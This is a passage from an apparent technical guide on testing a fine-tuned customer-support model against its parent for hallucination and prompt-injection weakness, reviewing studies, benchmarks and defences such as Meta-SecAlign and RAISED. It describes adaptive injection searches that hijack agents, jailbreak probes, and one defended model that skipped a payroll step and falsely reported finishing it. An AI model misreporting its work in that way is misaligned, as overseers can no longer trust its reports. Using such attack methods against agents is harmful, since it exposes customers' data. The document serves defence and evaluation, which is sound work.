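Suppose the control repeats 100 of the parent's 200 failures (50%), while the derivative repeats 150 (75%). If the control's 100 failures are spread evenly, it also fails 75 of the 150 items that both parent and derivative fail. Half of those shared failures may then reflect hard items rather than lineage. The actual overlap could be anywhere from 50 to 100 items, and the firm can count it from the item results. The failures that parent and derivative share but the control avoids are the best candidates for faults inherited through the weights.

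One control model is a weak basis for this estimate, since it will have its peculiarities, and even unrelated models' hallucinations can overlap heavily on a hard test. Two or three controls from different makers would be better. The firm should also test the merged model it kept from before quantisation, to separate new failures caused by the adapter from those caused by rounding.

### How many items are enough

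Real changes can easily go unnoticed in a small test. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested quantised versions of three models on tool-use tasks in Polish. The 8-bit and 3-bit versions of a 7-billion-parameter model got different grades on 15 of 67 tasks. One version did better on seven of these and the other on eight, so the p-value was 1.0. At 2 bits the damage was obvious even with so few tasks, as the model failed 21 that the 8-bit version had passed and passed only one that the 8-bit version had failed.

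In another of the models, with 11 billion weights, the 4-bit version failed 19 tasks that the 8-bit version passed, and passed one that the 8-bit version failed. For the 3-bit version, the counts were 12 and six. The p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons, but the firm still can't assume that milder compression is safer, and has to test the file it will use.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that two models are equivalent. To support that claim, Singh argues, a tester should declare in advance the largest difference that would be acceptable, *m*, and then show that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. If the models truly have the same accuracy and their grades differ on a share *d* of the items, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

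*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

In the firm's example, *d* is 0.13. Testing with a margin of two percentage points would take about 2,000 items, and a margin of one point would take about 8,000. If the true difference isn't zero, the test needs even more items. Singh applied this standard to sixteen published claims that compression had done little or no harm. None had a margin stated beforehand, and none came with item-by-item results for the tests it relied on.

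In this formula, the number of items a test needs depends on how often the two models disagree, so a hard test doesn't necessarily need more items than an easy one. At a margin of two points, Singh's typical figure is 749 items for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 2,164 for the broader and easier MMLU.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If the derivative's true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent trials, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A test with no mistakes in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate near 1%. At that rate, a firm that sends 10,000 replies a month would send about 100 with a hallucination. The limit is even weaker for prompt injection because it covers only attacks like those in the test.

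### When the grader is wrong

Many apparent changes in a model come from grading errors. Singh graded one set of a model's answers to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, twice, changing only the rule for extracting the final number from each answer. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Fine-tuning is especially likely to cause this kind of error because it changes the form of a model's answers as well as their content. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compares small models before and after fine-tuning on legal questions from Bangladesh. On Bangla exams, the grading program could not extract an answer from 26.1% of outputs from the parent with 2 billion weights, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning. If unreadable answers count as wrong, some of the improvement comes from neater formatting rather than better use of the law. Fine-tuning can also make outputs harder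 to grade. On the English exams, the parent never printed its reasoning as a separate block, but the fine-tuned model did so in 30.7% of outputs, which could confuse a grader that expected only an answer.

A strict grader can also miss real changes. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) changed only the collection of documents that a question-answering system searched. For 40 of 400 questions, the meaning of the system's answer changed consistently across repeated runs. In 35 of those 40, none of the answers matched the reference wording, so a grader that required an exact match marked them all wrong and recorded no change. A support model could likewise replace one invented part number with another, and the firm would count only an inherited failure.

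For injection, the most reliable evidence is usually the record of the model's actions. Zhang and colleagues used a program to check exact values, such as the refund amount, and a language model to judge free text, such as the body of an e-mail. Human reviewers agreed with 97.2% of a sample of these grades. The grader must check the attacker's goal separately from the user's task, because a model can complete both. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model also completed the user's task properly in 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed something in the application.

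Even a grader as accurate as Zhang and colleagues' can distort an item-by-item comparison. If it made independent mistakes on 2.8% of each model's answers, about 54 items in 1,000 would have exactly one wrong grade. Most of these would look like new failures or repairs, a large number compared with the 130 changes in the firm's example. If the grader errs equally often on both models, the false changes will split roughly evenly between failures and repairs and will mostly hide a real difference. If it makes more mistakes on one model because of its style, the false changes can suggest a difference where none exists.

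The remedy is to have a person regrade every item on which the models differ, without knowing which model wrote which answer. A sample of the other items is also worth checking, since the grader may have made the same mistake on both models' answers. The reviewer can also record partial hallucinations, as Alansari and Luqman's did when an answer dealt with the main question but added invented facts. An otherwise correct reply that invents a warranty period is a serious mistake for the firm.

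### Fine-tuning on descriptions of attacks

Few studies test both hallucination and prompt injection before and after the same fine-tuning. *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) does so for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the parent models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, is itself a derivative of Qwen3-8B.

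The training data was CyberLLMInstruct, a set of 54,928 instructions and responses that the same researchers had published earlier. They call it *pseudo-malicious* because it describes attacks step by step, sometimes in outline code, but contains no working malware. About 35% of it concerns malware and 25% phishing and other ways of deceiving people. They trained each model on the whole set three times.

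The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 reword the examples to add warnings about misuse, statements of the legal limits and explanations of how to use the information for defence. Other models they tried either refused to process the material or were impractical to run on so much text. They trained new "safety-enhanced" derivatives from the same four parents on the reworded set, rather than repairing the damaged ones.

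They tested all twelve models with *garak*, an open-source tool from NVIDIA that sends a model fixed sets of adversarial prompts, called *probes*, and counts how often the model fails to resist them. There were 14,395 tests in seven categories, including 5,425 for prompt injection and 3,910 for misinformation. The rates are averages over five runs.

| Model | Injection: parent | Injection: original data | Injection: reworded data | Misinformation: parent | Misinformation: original data | Misinformation: reworded data |
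|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% | 14.9% | 72.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% | 17.2% | 76.8% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% | 17.6% | 77.5% | 19.0% |

(The paper's text gives 77.5% as DeepSeek's injection rate, but according to its table that is the misinformation rate.)

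The paper doesn't compare parents and derivatives item by item, so nobody can calculate a carry-over rate from it. But the totals show that Mistral's derivative could have inherited only a small share of its injection failures. Even if it repeated all of its parent's failures, these would account for only 9.1 of the 68.7 points, so at least 59.6 points, or 87% of its failures, must be new.

In all four models, the reworded data brought injection failures below the parent's level but left misinformation above it. The other five categories also ended below the parent's level. Misinformation may have stayed higher because warnings teach a model to be cautious about dangerous requests without teaching it which facts are true. A firm that tested only for injection would have missed this problem.

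The comparison between the two sets of training data is the strongest part of the study. Both sets covered the same subjects in the same number of examples, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the damage. The way the examples presented the attacks accounted for most of the difference. The paper also claims that the models stayed technically useful, but it reports only failure rates and running times, and a model can avoid many failures by being less helpful.

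The injection figures also cover two jailbreaks, DAN and DUDE, which ask the model to play a character with no rules. Another probe hides a harmful request in a text the model has to process. Two more hide text in the codes Base64 and ROT13, so a model that had learned to decode these from security examples might fail more often. The probes nearest to ordinary injection try to make the model print a hateful sentence. The paper gives no separate rates for these probes, and none of them involves sending an e-mail or looking up a customer's order.

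The "misinformation" category also covers only some kinds of hallucination. Its probes test whether the model rejects false assertions or recommends software packages that don't exist. Two other hallucination tests, which include questions about prime numbers, are in the "embedding weaknesses" category, where the reworded data did bring failures below the parent's level. The rise in misinformation may therefore not apply to hallucination in general.

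The study's training data is the main reason not to apply its figures to the appliance firm. Training a model to explain phishing in detail is likely to make it less guarded. Support tickets contain no such explanations, although they may teach a model to comply with requests in e-mails. The study shows that fine-tuning can make both risks rise steeply together, but not that it usually does. ElZemity and colleagues present the work as independent validation of their earlier findings, but although the testing tool was new, the researchers and training data were the same.

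### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Because garak's probes are fixed, the 6.3% injection rate for Mistral's reworded derivative measures only how it handles prewritten attacks. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. Chen and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by testing seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks.

Each task came with an injection and a precise goal for the attacker, such as getting private data or changing a setting. The agent worked in a closed copy of the web pages and tools. A program then checked the agent's answer and any changes it had made to see whether the attack had succeeded. If it had failed, one language model analysed the agent's behaviour to find out why, and a second rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, format or position, but not the user's task or the rest of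 the page. This process stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

| Target model | Original injection succeeded | An adapted injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

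Testing with fixed injections understated the risk and put the models in the wrong order. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on that test, but once the attacks could adapt, Kimi K2 was the easiest model to hijack and Claude Sonnet 5 the hardest. Comparing a derivative with its parent could mislead in the same way. If both resist 99% of a public list of injections, the firm can't conclude that fine-tuning has left their resistance unchanged, or even tell which is safer.

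The success rate of adaptive attacks rises with the number of attempts, so the firm has to report both. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, attacks succeeded on 78.91% of tasks within eight attempts and on 93.55% within 64. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81.43% of the time when they only had to alter its answer, compared with 28.52% when they had to change something in the application. The second kind of attack is closer to the firm's main worry, which is that its model will send an e-mail it shouldn't.

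Lists of attacks also become incomplete over time. Chen and colleagues dated the injections they collected from real websites and classified each by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. A list the firm compiled in 2025 would include none of the 133 later combinations, which is one reason to repeat the tests after deployment.

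The paired method still works with adaptive attacks if the test item is the attacker's goal instead of a particular message. For the goal "send another customer's order history to this address", the firm would run the same search, with the same limit on attempts, against the parent, the derivative and the control. It would then record the same four counts. Since the search depends partly on chance, running it twice on the parent would show how much the results vary when the weights don't change.

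The control is just as necessary here. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from five makers, using a search that adapted its attacks to each model separately. On 284 of the 1,024 tasks, the search found a successful attack against every model. Some goals are apparently easy to achieve against almost any current model, whatever its lineage.

Finally, the firm should run the attacks that succeeded against the parent, unchanged, against both the derivative and the control. An outsider who guesses which base model the firm used can download it, practise on it in private, and send the firm only the messages that worked. If these attacks succeed much more often against the derivative than against the control, the derivative has inherited a weakness that such an attacker could use.

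## Reducing both risks while fine-tuning and afterwards

Suppose the paired tests show that the support model has forgotten some facts about older appliances and now follows injections that its parent resisted. The firm still has its base model and its tickets, so it can train the adapter again. To protect the model's knowledge, it can change which facts the examples contain, change their order, or restrict how far training alters the model. Resistance to injection needs separate training on examples that contain attacks. The firm can also add safeguards outside the model, which will still work if the weights change later.

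### Leaving out facts the parent doesn't know

Training a model on unfamiliar facts can disrupt its recall of familiar ones, and training it to imitate confident answers can lead it to guess. One precaution is to train only on facts the parent model can already recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this *knowledge-aligned* fine-tuning in *Stick to What You Know*. They compared several versions of it on an untuned Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using 3,468 crowd-sourced questions and answers.

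The hard part is determining which facts the model has already learned. In a method called Recall Rewrite, a second language model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on stored knowledge. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim passes if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the claims passed.

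After fine-tuning, each version of the model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia.

| Answers used for training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
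| Original answers without low-confidence claims (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original answers without claims the model couldn't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000. It also halved the number of supported claims, because the model declined to write half of the biographies. The model's headline score rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but that score counts every refusal as a fully supported answer. The average for the biographies it did write was about 52%.

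UNIT-cut, which removes claims to which the model assigns low probability, is a better choice for anyone who needs an answer every time. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100 with almost no loss of supported ones. Training the model on its own unchecked answers made it slightly less accurate, presumably because those answers also contained hallucinations.

A support model can pass a question to an employee, so the firm could tolerate more refusals than most. But deleting every fact the model doesn't know from the firm's tickets would remove the part numbers and delivery dates that customers ask about. The firm could keep these details by putting the relevant manual page or order record into each training prompt, so that the model can practise reading a part number instead of memorising it. Becker and colleagues' definition covers only claims that the answer doesn't take from the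 prompt, so it would exclude details the model reads there.

The firm's base model may also be better at refusing than the untuned Qwen model was. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of that model refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies. Fine-tuning on several years of confident support replies could make the firm's model less cautious, so the firm should keep tickets in the training data where an employee wrote that they would have to check.

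### Adding known facts late in training

Some firms will still want to train new facts into the weights. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mixture and order of the training examples make a large difference to hallucination. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining and left the rest unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the people and tested it on known people left out of fine-tuning.

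When the birth years in the training questions all belonged to unknown people, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by about three percentage points at most. A small number of new facts did much more harm if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same kind. If the firm's tickets are full of new part numbers, the firm should therefore include in the training data some part numbers that the base model already knows.

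Dang and colleagues also tried putting known facts at the end of training, which they call *KnownPatch*. The model first trained only on unknown facts, and known facts made up the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. With 20%, its accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well, so their position mattered as well as their content. Even a 5% patch gave substantially better results than shuffling.

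The patch also helped with kinds of facts it didn't contain, which suggests it does more than restore particular answers. After training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name in a question, and the patch partly reversed this.

The firm could try KnownPatch with little effort, since it mainly requires sorting the examples. Most of the evidence comes from invented people and a model with 1.5 billion weights, although the researchers repeated some of the experiments with real facts and larger models. The tests measured recall of old facts, so the firm would have to check separately that the patch hadn't erased the new ones. It should also monitor facts that its model recalls only occasionally, because a patch made of well-known facts might make them harder to retrieve. Kaplan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained only on well-known facts.

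### Freezing weights

If the firm wants its model to learn the style of the tickets but no new facts, it can freeze the weights that would store those facts. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part at a time on their mixture of known and unknown facts.

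| Weights trained | Known training facts answered correctly | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention weights preserved old knowledge because it almost completely prevented the model from learning new facts. The model also learned the task slightly less well. This approach would suit a support model that gets its facts from manuals. The firm could restrict its LoRA adapter to the attention matrices, although the experiment trained those weights directly, so an adapter's results may differ.

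Freezing weights to reduce hallucination might also affect prompt injection. If training can change only the attention weights, all the changes are in the part of the network that carries information from the customer's e-mail to the reply. That might disturb how the model treats instructions in the e-mail more than spreading the changes across the network would. This guess is too uncertain to rely on in either direction, but it is a good reason to repeat the injection tests even after a change meant only to reduce hallucination.

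### Limiting drift with self-distillation

When the model has to learn new facts and keep old ones, a developer can use self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, the teacher. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy as the teacher. They then trained the student on known and unknown facts together, and minimised

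*L* = *L*(task) + λ · *L*(distill)

The task term is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the next token of the training answer. The distillation term is the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

τ² · KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is the sum of *p*(*v*) · log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)) over every possible next token *v*, and it is zero if the two agree. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a temperature applied to both distributions. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. This temperature sharpens the distributions, which puts more weight on the most likely tokens.

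With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary fine-tuning. The student still learned nearly as many of the new facts, ending within 1.5 points of the ordinary model. LoRA and the other limits on the weights protected old facts much less, so it seems better to restrict the answers directly.

Freezing and self-distillation also worked on the Alpaca instructions. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each version's answers and how accurately each version answered factual questions.

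| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred by the judge | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, while freezing gave the best factual recall but somewhat lower answer quality. However, the preference rates come from the fourth pass through the data, where the researchers would have stopped, and the factual scores come from the end of training. No row therefore gives both scores for one finished model.

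In the firm's case, the penalty would keep the model's replies to ordinary tickets close to the teacher's. It would have little direct effect on replies to injected text, because hardly any tickets contain an injection. If the base model tends to obey instructions in e-mails, there is no reason to expect self-distillation to change that.

### Preference training against injection

*SecAlign* trains a model to prefer answering the real request over obeying an injected one. It needs no real attacks, because a program can generate simulated ones from a public set of instructions. In an example from *Meta-SecAlign*, the trusted instruction asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data is the word "omelette". The program adds an unrelated question from the same set, about the origins of yoga, to the data. The model is then trained to prefer responding with an omelette recipe over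 a history of yoga.

The training method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For each answer *y* to the injected input *x*, it calculates how much likelier the answer has become since training began:

*r*(*y*) = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here π is the probability under the current model and π₀ the probability under the frozen original. Training then minimises

−log σ(β · [*r*(desirable) − *r*(undesirable)])

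where σ converts a number into a probability, as before, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to the original. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. The formula does not say how the model should respond to an input without an injection, and this turned out to matter.

SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so a model could do well in training by ignoring the last instruction, whoever gave it. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request. The defended version of Llama-3.3-70B sometimes gave no response to such requests, and completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo tasks.

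Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts the injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of the examples and at the end in another 45%, while the remaining 10% imitate a finished reply followed by a new instruction. It also has the original model write both the desirable and the undesirable answer, each from a clean prompt, so the model isn't trained to imitate another model's style. Injections in a test called InjecAgent succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model was trained on its own answers and 28.5% of the time when it was trained on answers from GPT-5.

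| Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful injections, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Successful injections, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Successful injections found by a search on the defended model (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

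SecAlign's zeros in the table are weak evidence of security, because a model that does almost none of its own tasks will also do few of an attacker's. The jump in AgentDojo tasks completed under Meta-SecAlign occurred only with this Llama model, which before the defence often failed to call a tool or called the same tools repeatedly. The 2.7-point loss in web browsing is a better guide to the usual loss in performance. The last row shows that attack success rates that were near zero for known attacks rose under stronger ones.

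A defended model must still be able to use text that contains instructions. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the Meta-SecAlign model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. A support model needs this ability because appliance manuals consist largely of commands. The result also suggests that a model can stick closely to a text without becoming more likely to obey the instructions in it.

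Customers' e-mails are harder to handle than manuals because they contain the customer's legitimate request and possibly an attacker's instruction, both in text that the firm didn't write. Meta-SecAlign assumes that the application knows which parts of the input to trust, and it offers no protection if the model has to work that out itself. If the firm marks the whole e-mail as data, a well-defended model might ignore a customer's request for a copy of an invoice. The system prompt therefore has to specify which requests the model may fulfil on a customer's behalf, and the training examples should include such requests.

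### RAISED

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (October 2026) train models on clean and injected inputs together to try to prevent the loss of useful behaviour. They noticed that defended models often stopped halfway through harmless tasks. In one example, a user told the model to change a password without further help. According to a tool's output, the model needed a verification code, which it could look up, but the defended model asked the user for it. In another, according to a tool's output, somebody had to validate the timesheets before finalising the payroll. A defended model skipped the validation and claimed that it had finished the job.

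The payroll case shows how a defence against prompt injection can cause a hallucination. The model had learned to distrust instructions in tool outputs, so it skipped a necessary step and then made a false statement about its work. A test that counted only successful injections would record this case as a success for the defence.

RAISED starts by having the undefended model create its own training tasks. The model writes a small simulated environment with a few working tools, a user's request and a program that checks whether the task is complete. Many of the tasks require the model to follow legitimate directions in a tool's output. The model then attempts each task, and the researchers keep the 10,000 it completes. Finally, the model plays the attacker and writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.

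A frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher and reads only the clean version of each task. The student reads the clean version in about half of the cases and the injected version in the rest. For each token *i* of the teacher's response, training minimises

KL(*qᵢ* ‖ *pᵢ*)

where *qᵢ* is the teacher's distribution over the next token after the clean text, and *pᵢ* is the student's after the clean or injected text. The student thus learns to respond to an injected message as the teacher would have responded if the injection weren't there. The legitimate directions appear in both versions, so it has no reason to ignore them. To save space, the researchers store only the teacher's 256 likeliest tokens at each position and lump the rest together.

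They compared RAISED with other defences, including the Meta-SecAlign recipe, on three models. The table gives AgentDojo results for two of the models, showing tasks completed, tasks completed under attack, and successful attacks. Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs and tells the model not to follow instructions between the markers. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that removes any tool output it classifies as an injection.

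| Defence | Gemma-4-12B: tasks / under attack / attacks | Qwen3.8-27B: tasks / under attack / attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% / 64.0% / 39.5% | 88.7% / 80.0% / 5.8% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% / 55.8% / 43.9% | 89.7% / 85.4% / 0.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% / 42.9% / 16.1% | 88.7% / 58.6% / 2.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign recipe | 77.3% / 74.8% / 1.1% | 88.7% / 84.2% / 1.9% |
| RAISED | 83.5% / 80.5% / 1.0% | 87.3% / 84.1% / 0.9% |

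On Gemma, RAISED stopped as many attacks as the Meta-SecAlign recipe and lowered ordinary performance by one percentage point instead of seven. The difference was larger on AgentDyn, where some tasks require the agent to follow directions from third parties. Gemma completed 61.7% of these tasks without a defence, 60.0% with RAISED and 45.6% with the Meta-SecAlign recipe. On five other tool-use tests, none with injections, neither method did consistently better. RAISED therefore seems to have an advantage mainly on tasks where the agent must follow instructions in a tool's output.

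Much of that advantage may come from the training tasks. When the researchers applied DPO to RAISED's tasks, Gemma completed 82.2% of AgentDojo and 55.6% of AgentDyn, so better examples alone closed most of the gap. They also found that the tasks helped mainly because many contained legitimate directions. A firm that already has DPO software could get much of the benefit by adding examples in which the right response is to act on a customer's e-mail or a tool's message.

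Defensive training can also damage a model's other abilities if it goes on too long. Dhouib and colleagues stopped the Meta-SecAlign training early to limit its side effects. When they roughly doubled its length on a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A developer who chose the version with the fewest successful attacks would have picked one that failed most of these problems.

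RAISED has two limits that matter to the firm. First, the researchers claim robustness only against attacks written without reference to the defended model. They also tried a method that adapts its attacks, but in most cases it never succeeded even once, so it had nothing to learn from, and they rightly don't count that as evidence of safety. Second, the student copies its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher invents a warranty period when it reads a clean e-mail, RAISED trains the student to invent the same one when the e-mail contains an attack.

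The firm should therefore address hallucination before applying RAISED. This order would also avoid a conflict with KnownPatch, which needs its familiar facts near the end of training. Later defensive training could undo the patch, but RAISED is less likely to do so than DPO because it limits changes to the model's clean predictions. On the same data, DPO moved Gemma's predictions on ordinary questions about 30 times as far from the original model's as self-distillation did. Nobody has shown that KnownPatch followed by RAISED works, so the firm would need to repeat its factual tests after applying both.

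### When the parent already has a defence

The firm could avoid defensive training by starting from a parent that has already had it. Meta has released the weights of its defended 8-billion-weight Llama, the size the firm uses, under a commercial licence. The firm would still need to know whether the defence survives fine-tuning on support tickets. The main experiments in *Meta-SecAlign* and *RAISED* leave this serious gap for anyone who builds derivatives, because they test each model straight after defensive training, without further fine-tuning.

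Fine-tuning might well weaken the defence, just as ordinary fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals. The chat template is another risk, because Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted text its own role, separate from the system and user roles. Tickets in the ordinary format lack that role, so the firm should use it for customers' e-mails both in training and in the finished system.

The firm can test whether the defence survives fine-tuning by comparing four models: the ordinary Llama, the defended Llama, and a derivative of each, trained on the same tickets with the same settings. If the defended Llama's derivative resists injections no better than the other derivative, fine-tuning has erased the defence. If it resists them nearly as well as the defended Llama itself, the defence has survived this particular fine-tuning. The firm should test the 4-bit versions too, because defensive training changes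 the weights only slightly and rounding them could undo that change.

### Repairing a finished derivative

A firm that discovers a weakness after fine-tuning can apply Meta-SecAlign or RAISED to its finished support model instead of starting again, because both use a model's own answers as training targets. This seems safer than relying on a defence in the parent model to survive fine-tuning. The firm would have to train the unquantised version and then quantise the result again.

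The strength of some defences can be adjusted after training. Meta-SecAlign's defence is a LoRA adapter, and scaling down the adapter's contribution gives a model between the undefended and defended versions, with no further training. In tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the attack success rate fell steadily as the adapter's contribution grew, while average performance declined only slightly. The firm could adjust the adapter until its model still follows legitimate requests in e-mails.

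The firm could also add the base model's defence adapter to the support model, as in merging by task arithmetic. The adapter and the support model share a base model, as merging usually requires, but Meta-SecAlign fitted the adapter to weights that the firm has since changed. The merged model would need the same tests as any other new derivative.

Other repair methods, such as SafeTune and Safety Direction Adapter, are meant to restore safety that fine-tuning has removed. Their tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which provides little evidence about its resistance to injection and none about whether it invents part numbers. A repair that reduces one of the two risks may leave the other, as in the cyber-security models that ended up with fewer injection failures than their parent models but still produced more misinformation.

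### Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Protections that don't depend on the weights are the easiest to keep when the firm changes its base model. The most useful one against hallucination is *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages in the prompt. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining better suited to adding new knowledge than fine-tuning. When the firm launches a dishwasher, it can add the manual to the collection on the same day without changing the weights, so it doesn't risk disrupting what the model knows about older dishwashers.

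Retrieval doesn't stop the model from misreading a passage or adding to it. The firm can make these errors easier to catch by requiring the model to cite a manual page for each part number or instruction. A simple program can then check that the part number appears on that page and send the reply to an employee if it doesn't. This check catches a part number that the model made up, but not one that the manual lists for a different machine.

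Any document in the collection could also contain an injection. If the collection holds only the firm's own manuals, an attacker would have to tamper with those. Adding old tickets or customer reviews might improve the answers, but an instruction that an attacker sent last year could then appear in the prompt for an unrelated customer today. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping customers' text out of the collection, or by having an employee write the useful facts into one of the firm's own documents.

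Prompt changes and filters may also help, but they have to suit the model. Spotlighting was as effective as RAISED on Qwen in AgentDojo and needed no training, yet on Gemma it let slightly more attacks through than having no defence. On both models, PromptGuard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by about 21 percentage points. When it flags an output, it deletes all of it, including the information the user needed. If it deletes a customer's message or a manual page, a support model might invent what was in it. The firm should instead pass flagged messages to an employee.

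### Limiting what the model can reach

The firm's worst case is an e-mail that makes the model send a customer's order history to a stranger. No training method reviewed here makes that impossible, but restricting access to the order database can. The program that calls the database should take the customer's account number from a verified login, never from the model. A successful injection could then retrieve only the orders of the person who sent it. The sender's e-mail address is not enough to identify the customer because attackers can forge it.

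The same approach works for sending replies. The program can send each one to the account's registered address and give the model no way to choose another. For refunds, it can reject any amount larger than the one in the order record. This also protects against false claims about company policy, since the payment no longer depends on the model's version of the policy.

CaMeL, a system that Dhouib and colleagues describe alongside their own, applies this idea more generally. It uses the user's trusted request to fix the sequence of actions before the model reads any outside text, and it enforces rules about which data may go where. In a support mailbox, the request comes from outside, so the firm would have to write the permitted sequences in advance. One sequence might let the model look up a delivery and report its date, and another might let it send a copy of an invoice. Any other request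 would go to an employee.

These limits can increase hallucination if the model isn't told about them. A model without access to delivery records may have learned from thousands of tickets that customers receive a delivery date, and it may make one up. The firm should state in the system prompt what the model can't look up, have blocked tools return a clear message instead of an empty result, and test each restriction with questions that can't be answered without the blocked information.

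## Monitoring a derivative in use

The appliance firm's test results apply to one version of its model in one application, and they can go out of date even if nobody changes the weights. No list of tests covers every question a customer might ask or every message an attacker might send. Once the model is answering customers, the firm has to know which changes require new tests and look for hallucinations and injections in the live mail.

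### When to test again

Each change in the table should make the firm repeat some or all of its paired tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model | All | The new base model and the derivative now in use |
| Further fine-tuning or merging | All | Every model that went into the new one |
| New quantisation | All, on the exact file the firm will run | The unquantised model |
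| New chat template or system prompt | Injections and unanswerable questions | The same weights with the old text |
| New tool, or wider access for an old one | Ordinary tasks and attacks that try to misuse the tool | The application without the change |
| Newly published attack | The attack and reworded versions of it | The parent and an unrelated control |

A new base model requires the most work. The firm trained its adapter for the old weights, so it has to train another for the new ones and can't assume that any earlier result still holds.

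Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing its weights. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran the same attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. Attacks that could adapt over a conversation succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A firm that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore lose much of its protection against these attacks.

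### When to hold a release

Conley and Chang propose a simple release rule. A company identifies the three attack techniques and the three types of content with the highest attack success rates. It holds a new release for review if any of these six rates has risen by more than three percentage points since the last release.

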